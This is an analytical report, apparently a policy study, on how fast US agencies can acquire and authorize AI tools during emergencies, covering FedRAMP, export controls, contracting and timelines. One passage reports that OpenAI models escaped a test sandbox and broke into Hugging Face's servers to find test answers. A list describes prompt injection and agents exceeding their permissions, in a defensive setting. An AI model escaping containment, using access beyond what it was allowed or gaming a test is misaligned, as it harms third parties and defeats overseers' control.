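On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

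Any federal agency that used these models through Anthropic's ordinary service should have lost them too, since the company said it would make no exceptions. Some federal users did lose access that month, though perhaps for another reason. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the models' return for Nextgov/FCW, which had reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5 "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute". That wording suggests that the February dispute was the cause, so it remains unknown how many federal users lost access because of the export order.

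A copy on a classified network might have stayed in use after the June order, because Anthropic could not have switched it off remotely and its users would normally all be US citizens. The civilian duty officer, who uses the vendor's cloud, would have had no such protection. If the summarizer had used Fable 5, a 19-day outage would have covered nearly all of a three-week emergency. The order named only two models, so the vendor could probably have returned to an older version of Claude, provided the agency had kept its approval and test results for that version.

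### How long replacement took

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff in early March to remove Claude within 180 days. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on June 8, more than three months after the ban, the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI. About a week after the 180-day deadline, Michael estimated that roughly a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and he expected to finish by the end of September.

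This was a priority for the Pentagon's leaders, and users could generally keep working with Claude in the meantime. A command that lost its model overnight would have had nothing to use while it waited for a replacement. Nobody has published a list of what the Pentagon had to reauthorize. According to the court record, though, the cloud provider and the military normally tested the security of each new version of Claude, then gave it realistic tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. A model from a different company would need at least these tests, as well as a contract and a place on the network.

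For the summarizer, the vendor would also have to rewrite the instructions it had tailored to Claude. The agency would then run its old flood reports through the new model to check for missing facts. It could keep the user accounts, the data connections and much of the security evidence. As with any major change of model, it would have to review the ATO and, for a high-impact use, the impact assessment. If the agency had done none of this in advance, it would probably need weeks, and possibly months.

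### Would several suppliers help?

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute. He told Vincent that the Pentagon's only model could also have fallen behind its competitors. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that access to several models also helps people learn, because they can compare answers and see that the systems have different strengths.

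A second supplier can greatly reduce the risk of losing access to every model at once. If each of two models had a 1 in 20 chance of being unavailable during an emergency, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 400. In practice, some causes are shared. The two models may run in the same cloud, one export order could cover both companies, or the Pentagon could demand terms that neither company will accept. GSA's new AI clause gives the government another way to suspend a model.

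Each additional supplier also adds work. Suppose each company releases a new model every two months and one team needs a week to test it. One supplier would take up six weeks of the team's year, and eight would take up 48. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies could therefore overwhelm a small testing staff or tempt it to test less. Approval work doesn't always grow with the number of suppliers, however. Eight separate products would each need their own security controls, but models that run behind the same software on an authorized platform can share most of them.

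An agency still has to test and install a model after signing an agreement, so a reasonable compromise for a crisis tool is to have one main model and one fully approved backup from a different company, preferably in a different cloud. The agency would test both on the same reports after each update and practice switching between them. If the backup's contract charges only for use, the backup would cost little while idle, apart from the staff time to keep it ready.

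An open-weight model is another possible backup, because the agency can keep its own copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. The government could still prohibit its use, and the agency would need its own computers and engineers to run it. The copy would also become outdated, which might be acceptable for summarizing flood reports but not for finding software flaws that a newer model can exploit.

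## Whether the security reviews make the government safer

Some delay would be justified if it kept insecure products out of government. But a review protects an agency only if it uncovers serious flaws and either the vendor fixes them or officials refuse the product. In the best-documented recent case, FedRAMP took more than four and a half years to review a Microsoft cloud service, and its reviewers still could not tell how secure it was.

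### Microsoft's government cloud

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's email, chat and office software for sensitive government work. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and it reached FedRAMP for final review that April. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reconstructs the review from internal documents and interviews.

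FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between its servers and where it is encrypted. Without the diagrams, the reviewers could not tell whether an intruder could read messages in transit. Microsoft said the request was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where in transit the data was encrypted. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

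FedRAMP gave up in October 2023, after 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of staff time. Those hours equal about 12 weeks of work for one person, spread over three and a half years. Most of the delay evidently came from waiting for usable answers rather than checking them.

Waterman restarted the review after he became director in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package, email and Teams. The team found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported that it lacked confidence in the system's security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report on the system's deficiencies. In its summary, the team explained that a refusal would affect several agencies that already used the service.

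Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. The company says that it found other ways to share the information, that its products meet federal requirements, and that it has kept to the conditions. It also says FedRAMP never passed on the team's final criticisms. GSA, answering for FedRAMP, said that agencies must judge for themselves whether a service is secure enough, and that the program only has to give them the information to do so. In 2024, OMB had described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP's experts would test vendors' claims.

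People who want careful reviews can point to this case. A reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem whenever it managed to see inside part of Microsoft's system. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized, and stole senior officials' emails. A quicker review of GCC High would probably have revealed even less.

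But the delay protected nobody, because agencies were using GCC High throughout. As the review went on, more of them came to depend on the service, which made it harder to reject. The reviews also missed an important risk. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, revealed that engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department systems by instructing American "escorts", who often lacked the expertise to spot malicious code. The Pentagon's IT agency did not know until ProPublica asked. Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High and did not mention it in its written security plan for the Justice Department. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials in other ways, and it has since stopped using engineers in China for government systems.

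Agencies could end up in the same position with AI. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the cheap AI deals of 2025 with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s. If thousands of staff already rely on an almost free chatbot when a reviewer finds a serious flaw, officials may again decide that they cannot reject it. An approved backup from another company would make rejection easier.

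ProPublica investigated GCC High because the review had gone badly, so the case does not show how often reviews fail.

### Who pays the assessors and who checks their work

Vendors hire the independent assessors who test their products, so an assessor who is too strict may lose customers. FedRAMP knew about this problem and encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they would not put in their reports. According to a former reviewer, the two firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed. An agency that read only the official report would have seen a recommendation to approve.

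Kratos denies this account. It says it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan. GSA says the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, but a missing encryption diagram is harder for outsiders to notice than missing money.

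Assessors also depend on what vendors show them. The Justice Department has charged a former employee of the technology company Accenture with hiding a cloud product's weaknesses from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

FedRAMP's new rules address some of these weaknesses. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents or screenshots. FedRAMP no longer asks assessors for an overall recommendation when it certifies a service without an agency sponsor. In those cases, a vendor can't pay for a favorable verdict, but an assessor also has no formal way to say that the whole product is unfit. Assessors give their results to the vendor, which keeps them in its own records, but the assessors must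 confirm that the vendor has not improperly altered the results. Assessors also take part in FedRAMP's own assessment and explain their concerns.

Vendors still choose and pay their assessors. FedRAMP can assess a service itself only if it has explicitly prioritized that service, which it describes as "extremely rare". It has few people for this work. DOGE made cuts to the program early in Trump's second term, and by March 2026 it had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million. A few months later it was overseeing 662 services, or roughly 27 per employee.

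FedRAMP approved a record number of services in 2025 despite the cuts, but the cuts plausibly limited how closely its staff could examine each one. The program expects agencies to judge the remaining risk, but many agencies are short of security staff too. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that only three of the systems had full continuous monitoring. The agencies also did not always review the security reports that vendors sent them. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but a 2023 GAO study of four other agencies found similar gaps.

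### What can go wrong with AI in particular

Even a thorough review of ordinary software flaws could miss several problems in the emergency summarizer:

- **Hidden instructions.** A language model receives the officer's request and the field reports as text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences are orders. A line in one report could make it describe a flooded hospital as safe.
- **Leaks of sensitive data.** A model that can read victims' files and also open web pages could put someone's address into a web request. Encryption would not prevent this, because the model has permission to read the file.
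- **Agents that exceed their permissions.** An agent might find a password in a document and use it to enter a system that nobody meant it to reach.
- **Changes between versions.** A new model might follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, or refuse legitimate questions about a disease outbreak.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 outcomes for 20x vendors to demonstrate. None mentions AI models, prompts or the quality of a model's answers, although several limit the damage a misled model could do.

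| Risk | What the 20x indicators cover | What the agency would have to test for its ATO |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Nothing specific | Whether instructions planted in sample reports change the summary |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Encryption, access rights and limits on network traffic | Whether the model reveals records to the wrong person or website |
| Agents that exceed their permissions | Minimum access for people and software accounts, secure logins and activity logs | Whether an agent misuses its access or finds a way around the limits |
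| Changes between versions | Logs and automated tests of changes to the service | Whether the new model does worse on the same tasks |

A vendor could meet the indicator on testing changes with automated tests showing that the service starts, accepts logins and encrypts files after an update. Those tests don't check the accuracy of the model's output, so they would pass even if the new model left half the injured people out of a report.

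An assessor who notices this may not be able to insist on more, because the new rules forbid "ghost rules", meaning any requirement that FedRAMP has not written down. This is a sensible protection against assessors who invent paperwork, but it also means that assessors cannot require a test for hidden instructions without a written rule. FedRAMP's conditions for fast-tracking chatbots require vendors to keep customers' data separate, but do not cover hidden instructions, agents or new versions.

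An agency can add AI tests when it considers the ATO, and some ordinary security controls could be extended to cover them. Penetration testing, for example, could include attempts to mislead the model. But Precision Federal, a government contractor, lists several ways agencies can miss AI problems: testers attack only the servers, monitoring covers only the computers and not the model's behavior, and nothing filters hidden instructions. The list doesn't show how often these failures occur, but it is consistent with Carroll's finding that some assessors are unfamiliar with even ordinary cloud services.

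OMB separately requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it. The largest gap is probably in tools that officials have classed as not high-impact, because the ATO may be the only formal check on them.

Testing also cannot remove the risk entirely. If the agency plants hidden instructions in 100 old reports and only one works, an attacker who sent 100 such reports during a flood would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Restricting what the summarizer can do is safer than relying on it to ignore every hidden instruction. If it can only read reports and write a summary, a hidden instruction can mislead the duty officer but cannot make the summarizer email victims' addresses to a stranger. The agency could decide on such limits in an afternoon, so they need not lengthen the approval much.

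### The demand to fix flaws within days

Waterman gave his warning to slow vendors at a conference in Washington on July 23, 2026. He said companies should not be selling software to anyone if they cannot deal within days with known, exploitable flaws exposed to the internet, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had loosened the models' safeguards to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. OpenAI said they seemed to be trying to finish the test, not to do harm. Hugging Face counted thousands of actions over a single weekend, when a security team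 that works office hours might have missed them all.

FedRAMP's new rules give vendors two or four days, depending on the possible harm, to start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws that attackers can reach over the internet. Vendors on the 20x path must also check their machines at least every three days. Most services on the old path have been scanning once a month, so a flaw that appeared just after a scan could go unnoticed for about a month.

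In June, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning insufficient and moved up the deadline for every certified service to follow the new rules, from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. Vendors that are not ready can continue under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP says it will revoke their certifications. Waterman announced no further penalties in July.

After GCC High, it is uncertain whether FedRAMP would remove a product that many agencies use, but it has begun to act against vendors that do not respond at all. In a July test of whether vendors answer urgent messages, FedRAMP (2026) heard from 652 services and began steps toward revoking the certifications of the ten that failed. The test only required vendors to answer an email, which is much easier than repairing a flaw.

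AI is also finding flaws faster than some companies can fix them. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026. A Microsoft manager told engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. FedRAMP lets vendors reduce a risk in other ways until they have a full repair, such as by disconnecting the affected feature from the internet. That could leave a duty officer without a feature they need in an emergency.

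### Is faster review weaker review?

Reformers argue that automated evidence is faster and safer. Nextgov's *Compliance theater is over* (2026), an opinion article, contends that attacks now move too quickly for periodic reviews to catch them. This is persuasive for ordinary flaws, since a daily automated check will usually find them sooner than a yearly assessment.

The vendor writes these checks, though, and may leave out whatever it finds hard to measure. Microsoft might have reported daily on thousands of servers and still been unable to show where its data was encrypted. More frequent evidence also helps an agency only if a person or software reads it, and GAO's findings suggest this does not always happen.

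FedRAMP has recently sped up its reviews in two ways, which probably affect security differently. It cleared the old backlog in 2025 partly by having reviewers settle for enough information to judge the risk, so some products may have received less scrutiny than before. Under 20x, assessors have to look more closely at how a service works, so a shorter review could also be a better one. Neither possible effect has been tested against what happened to the services afterward.

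Counting breaches would take too long to settle the question. By early November 2026, only eight services had full 20x certifications. If each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of no serious breaches that year would be about 85% (0.98⁸), even if 20x did nothing for security. A simple comparison with the old path would also favor 20x, because many 20x products are new and designed for the cloud, while some products on the old path contain decades-old code.

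Other data could give an answer sooner:

- FedRAMP could publish how long vendors take to fix serious flaws. The same rules will soon apply to every service, so researchers could compare each service's repair times before and after the change.
- Testers could plant harmless faults in services on both paths and record how many the vendor, the assessor and the agency each notice.
- Government security teams could attack a random sample of certified services without telling the vendors when.
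- Agencies could report how often they open the evidence and what they do about it.

For AI services, the same teams would need to plant hidden instructions and repeat the test with each new model. Since July, FedRAMP (2026) has shown on its public marketplace which services are under a corrective plan. That identifies some vendors with problems, but a service without one may still have flaws that nobody has found.

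## What the government can skip or speed up in an emergency

In an emergency, officials can lawfully shorten most of the steps between an AI product and its users. They can sign a contract without full competition, approve a system for a limited time, and give people access to classified information before their clearances are complete. An agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI. Agencies took several of these shortcuts during the pandemic in 2020. In 2026, they tried to get a restricted AI model quickly for cyber defense.

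### Urgent contracts

Federal law lets an agency skip full competition if waiting would seriously harm the government. The contracting officer must approach as many companies as practicable, which may mean only one. The officer can write the required justification after signing the contract. The contract can last no more than a year unless the agency head approves a longer one.

The older text of the FAR's emergency chapter, *Part 18* (2026), lists the urgency exception along with other shortcuts, such as asking for offers orally. The rewritten chapter in the *FAR Overhaul* instead refers officials to a list on a government website. GSA has told its staff to follow the new text. The rewrite did not remove the urgency exception, because it comes from a statute.

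Under the new chapter, agency heads can still raise the spending limits below which staff may use simpler procedures in certain emergencies, including disasters and cyberattacks against the United States. Since October 2025 the main limit has been $350,000 normally and $1 million for such emergencies inside the country. To defend against or recover from an attack, an agency head can also let staff buy any product under the lighter rules for commercial goods. This power would help more with a custom tool than with the emergency summarizer, which is already a commercial product.

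An AI emergency may not clearly fit these categories. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, nobody had ordered an attack. If something similar happened to a federal system, lawyers might have to decide whether it was a cyberattack against the United States before an agency head could use the extra powers. The urgency exception is safer to rely on because it depends on the harm from delay, whatever caused the emergency.

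Even in an emergency, an agency needs funding for a contract and has to check the supplier. Leaders of the Department of Veterans Affairs say an ordinary contract can take two years, but the department moved much faster in April 2020. It agreed to buy 6 million protective masks for $34.5 million from Federal Government Experts, a small company with no record of supplying them. ProPublica reported that the company delivered none, and its owner later pleaded guilty to fraud. The department lost time but didn't pay for the masks, because it had agreed to pay only on delivery.

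Payment on delivery protects an agency less when it buys AI than when it buys masks. Missing masks are easy to notice, but a bad tool for summarizing flood reports would still produce a neat page of text every hour. The agency could make payment depend on a test with old reports, which might take a day or two. It would also need to ask for data rights before signing.

### Temporary approvals and clearances

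The RMF sets no minimum time for an ATO. An authorizing official who is willing to accept the risk can sign one the same day, with conditions and an early expiry date. For the summarizer, the official might allow 30 days of use by duty officers only, with no medical records and no connection to email. Under the Pentagon's long-standing RMF policy, an official needs permission from the chief information officer of their part of the military before approving a system with serious unresolved weaknesses.

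A conditional ATO postpones some of the security work, but somebody still has to set up the accounts, restrict what the software can reach, and learn enough about it to choose sensible conditions. The official who grants it remains responsible if the system is breached, so they still have the usual reasons to be cautious. Conditions are also hard to enforce once people depend on a product. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High with conditions partly because agencies were already using it.

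Interim clearances can shorten the wait for engineers. For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can grant one after checking the application form, fingerprints, citizenship and some records. The full investigation continues in the meantime. If the initial checks reveal a possible problem, such as large debts, the engineer usually has to wait for the final decision. An interim clearance generally does not give access to sensitive compartmented information.

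President Obama's 2009 order on classified information contains a stronger emergency power. An agency head or a designee can disclose secrets to someone who is not otherwise eligible to see them if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Officials must limit what they disclose and how many people receive it. A commander could show an uncleared engineer the secret report that made the summarizer fail, but the engineer would still need an escort, access to the secure room, and enough familiarity with the system to repair it.

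### The Pentagon's remote-work system of 2020

The best precedent for fast approval is the Commercial Virtual Remote environment, a version of Microsoft Teams that the Defense Department introduced when its staff began working from home during the pandemic. It opened in late March 2020, about two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. By April 13 it had more than 900,000 accounts, according to Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer. The department had added 250,000 of them in one day.

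Officials could move this fast partly because they accepted tight limits on what data the system could hold. It ran at IL2, the department's grade for information that needs no special protection, so staff had to keep most sensitive files elsewhere. The rollout also took unusually little work because Microsoft already had the servers and the finished software, people could log in from their own computers, and most users needed little training to join a video call.

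The department called the system temporary and planned to close it in December 2020, but extended it until June 2021 while the military services moved to a permanent version at IL5. Replacing the temporary system therefore took more than a year longer than opening it had.

A general-purpose chatbot for public information could probably follow the same path. It would run on the vendor's existing servers, and staff could start with simple tasks such as summarizing news reports. A tool that must read victims' files or secret reports would be more like the permanent system, and an emergency authorization to operate (ATO) would leave most of the work such a tool needs undone.

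### How agencies got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department.

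Agencies soon asked whether they could use Mythos. By mid-April OMB had replied in an email that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Civilian agencies had good reason to ask, since the Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the banks. But in February the administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, the company the White House was now negotiating with.

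| Organization | When it had access in 2026 | Time from announcement | Known basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 companies and other organizations | April | Two weeks or less | Anthropic selected them |
| NSA | By April 19 | 12 days or less | White House permission for continued use, reported in May |
| Commerce Department's AI testing center | By April 21, reportedly | 14 days or less | Testing |
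| CISA | Around June 10 | About nine weeks | Not public |
| Several other civilian agencies | Still waiting in early June | More than eight weeks | None |

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the agency to keep using Anthropic's model, Mythos. Officials were still finalizing a classified contract in late May, more than a month after the NSA had begun using the model.

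CISA waited much longer, getting full access about a week before June 17, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. It is unclear from these reports whether CISA or the NSA granted an ATO for Mythos, so the case does not show how quickly an agency can grant an emergency ATO.

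Other agencies' technology chiefs complained mainly about that White House office. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), one source said agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. Another said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. The sources were all anonymous, but they agreed that many officials had received little direction. Anthropic held its own briefings for those officials in early May.

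The long wait for Mythos was unusual in that the developer was restricting the model for safety and the government was fighting the developer in court. By contrast, Nextgov/FCW reported that GPT-5.6 reached federal users through an already certified service less than four weeks after its public release. But the most useful model in a fast AI emergency may well be one that its developer considers too dangerous to release widely. Agencies would then need permission from both the company and the White House, and the FAR and the RMF set no deadline for either approval.

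On June 19, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) attributes the loss to the June export restrictions, not to the Pentagon's designation. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. But a US official reportedly said that the NSA's red teams, who attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. An agency that gets a tool through an improvised arrangement may have no contract to fall back on when the arrangement ends.

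### Early access under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through classified tests. The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

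Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model before the public does, so the government could have access more than 30 days before the public. The access is subject to confidentiality rules and limits on use and disclosure. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

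Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but OpenAI itself confirmed the request. If companies feel obliged to take part, the government will probably see more models early, but the companies may also release them later.

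Early access for testing gives an operational agency little it can use directly. The emergency agency's duty officer would have no account on the test system, and the limits on use might forbid loading field reports into it. The testers' approval to examine a model would not serve as an ATO for anyone else. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI showed the government the model's abilities before the limited release on June 26, but ordinary federal users did not get the model until after its public release in July.

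The testers' findings could be much more useful than the model. The order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can confirm software flaws and coordinate fixes. If the NSA used a new model during the 30 days and found a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, the software's maker could write a fix and the hospitals could install it without using the model. The confidentiality terms would have to let the NSA share the flaw quickly, and the hospitals would need staff to install the fix.

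A separate part of the order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This access could eventually help more than early testing does, but the order provides no money of its own, and a rural hospital would still need someone who can use the tools.

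### What still takes time after approval

Permission to use a model helps an agency only if it has computers that can run it. The CIA and the NSA had been unable to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified clouds because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were in short supply. Mythos could also run on older chips, which the NSA had, and officials told the New York Times that Wiles had let the agency keep the model as a way around the shortage.

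Getting the newer chips takes longer than getting an emergency approval. The White House approved a $9 billion request that Congress still had to approve, and redirected $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Even if the money came immediately, the cloud companies would need time to build data centers with enough power, liquid cooling and security. They cannot quickly convert commercial data centers to classified work.

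Staff also have to act on what an AI tool finds. CISA's team for testing other agencies' defenses used Mythos to scan government code and found a "large number" of flaws, anonymous sources told CPO Magazine. A person must confirm that each flaw is real, judge how dangerous it is, and repair it without breaking the service. If Mythos reported 1,000 possible flaws and each took an expert two hours to check, ten experts working 40 hours a week would need five weeks for the checks alone. CISA has few people to spare, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported a proposal to cut up to 766 more of its jobs, although the agency was also planning to hire.

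An agency also has to know what to scan. Polk, the OMB official, said many agencies were still trying to account for every device and outside service on their networks, MeriTalk reported. Getting the model quickly does not protect a server the agency has forgotten, and compiling the missing records during an attack would occupy the people needed to stop it.

The administration has ordered work on several of these problems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave officials until early September to plan more computing for national security agencies. It gave them until early October to start shared exchanges for data and models and to develop training in AI. OPM had the same October deadline to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, much like the standby teams Forethought proposed.

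These measures address what emergency powers cannot supply, but a planned data center still has to be built, and a new reserve still needs people who are ready to be called. The experts could help most if they had clearances, accounts and practice on the agencies' systems before an emergency. Otherwise they could spend the first weeks of the emergency waiting for access while agency staff explained how everything worked.

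## Approval times set against the speed of an AI emergency

### The longest chain of steps

The time it takes an agency to get a usable tool is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. It runs from when the agency decides it wants the tool to when trained staff can use it on real data.

Suppose a civilian emergency agency wants a tool that forecasts which hospitals will run out of beds during a cyberattack. The agency needs a contract before the vendor can connect the tool to its records. In the meantime, the vendor can seek FedRAMP certification. The ATO has to wait for both the connection and the certification. While the security official considers the ATO, the agency can test the forecasts and write the impact assessment. Final training follows all of these steps.

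time = max(contract + connection, certification) + max(ATO, impact review) + training

Here "max" means the longer of the two times in brackets.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3 weeks | 24 months |
| Connection to records | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| FedRAMP certification | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| Agency ATO | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| High-impact testing and review | 3 weeks | 2 months |
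| Final training | Half a week | 1 week |

The low contract figure is for an order from GSA's catalogs, and the high one is the two years that leaders at Veterans Affairs described. The eight-week figure is about how long Perplexity took to get the Class C certification that Will reported. Nobody has published a typical time for an ATO, so the two ATO figures are assumptions, and most of the others are rough.

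Low: max(3 + 4, 8) + max(4, 3) + 0.5 = 12.5 weeks

High: max(24 + 6, 12) + max(6, 2) + 0.25 = about 36 months

In the high estimate, cutting the certification time from 12 months to six saves nothing, because the contract and connection, which proceed in parallel with certification, take 30 months. Halving the contract time instead saves a year. In the low estimate, halving the certification time saves only one week, because the contract and connection then determine the total time.

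By the same arithmetic, FedRAMP's reforms help agencies whose other steps are quick. Certification took roughly two and a half years on the old path. An agency that could do everything else at the low estimate would have waited longer than that for the forecasting tool, and now might wait three months. An agency that needed two years for the contract and six months to connect the tool would have gained nothing.

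Both estimates assume the agency already has the money. If it needs a new budget request, it could wait another 21 months before signing the contract.

### A chatbot update and a tool on a secret network

Adding a new model to an approved chatbot takes far fewer steps. The agency already has the contract, the ATO and the users, so it only has to wait for the vendor to add the model and then check that the answers have not become worse. The low estimate is two days, based on OpenAI's one-day figure for GPT-5.6 plus a day of checks on saved examples. The high estimate is about two months, because an agency using Amazon's government cloud would have waited 46 days and might then spend two weeks on tests. Its staff could keep using the previous model meanwhile.

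The chain is longest on a secret network. Suppose a military command wants its own copy of the hospital forecasting tool from a vendor that has never done classified work. FedRAMP does not apply, so the main chain is the contract, then clearances, then installation and connection, then the ATO.

In the best case, the command already has suitable computers and signs an other transaction agreement in eight weeks. The vendor works through a partner whose cleared engineers install and connect the tool in six weeks, and the ATO takes another eight weeks. The total is 22 weeks, or about five months. This estimate is optimistic because replacing Claude with an OpenAI model on Maven may have taken more than four months, even though Maven already had its users and data.

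If the vendor had to get clearances for its own engineers, the average wait of 197 days for a secret clearance would bring the total to almost a year. The high estimate is four years, with 24 months for the contract, nine months until the last engineer has a clearance, three months for installation and 12 months for the ATO.

### Three lengths of warning

Warning here means the time between the day officials realize they need a tool and the day they need it working.

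| Tool | Estimated time | A few days' warning | Three months' warning | Eighteen months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model in an approved chatbot | 2 days to 2 months | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| New forecasting tool at a civilian agency | 3 months to 3 years | No | Barely, at best | Yes, if the contract is fairly quick |
| New tool on a secret network | 5 months to 4 years | No | No | Only if most steps go well |

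With 18 months of warning, the civilian agency has a reasonable chance of being ready. If the connection and the ATO take three months each, it can spend almost a year on the contract. The command has only six months to sign a contract if clearances take seven months, installation two and the ATO three.

Emergency powers help most in the middle column. If the civilian agency signed an urgent contract in a few days and its security official approved a certified product in one day, the agency would still need four weeks to connect the tool and a few days to train people. It could have the forecasts in a little over five weeks, with almost eight weeks of a three-month emergency left. The command might need about seven weeks, using the same shortcuts and a partner's cleared engineers.

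### How fast AI is improving

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

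The main measurement, an index that combines scores from many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the conclusion on trust. Most of the tests have clear answers, so AI may be improving more slowly at forecasting hospital bed needs in a confused emergency.

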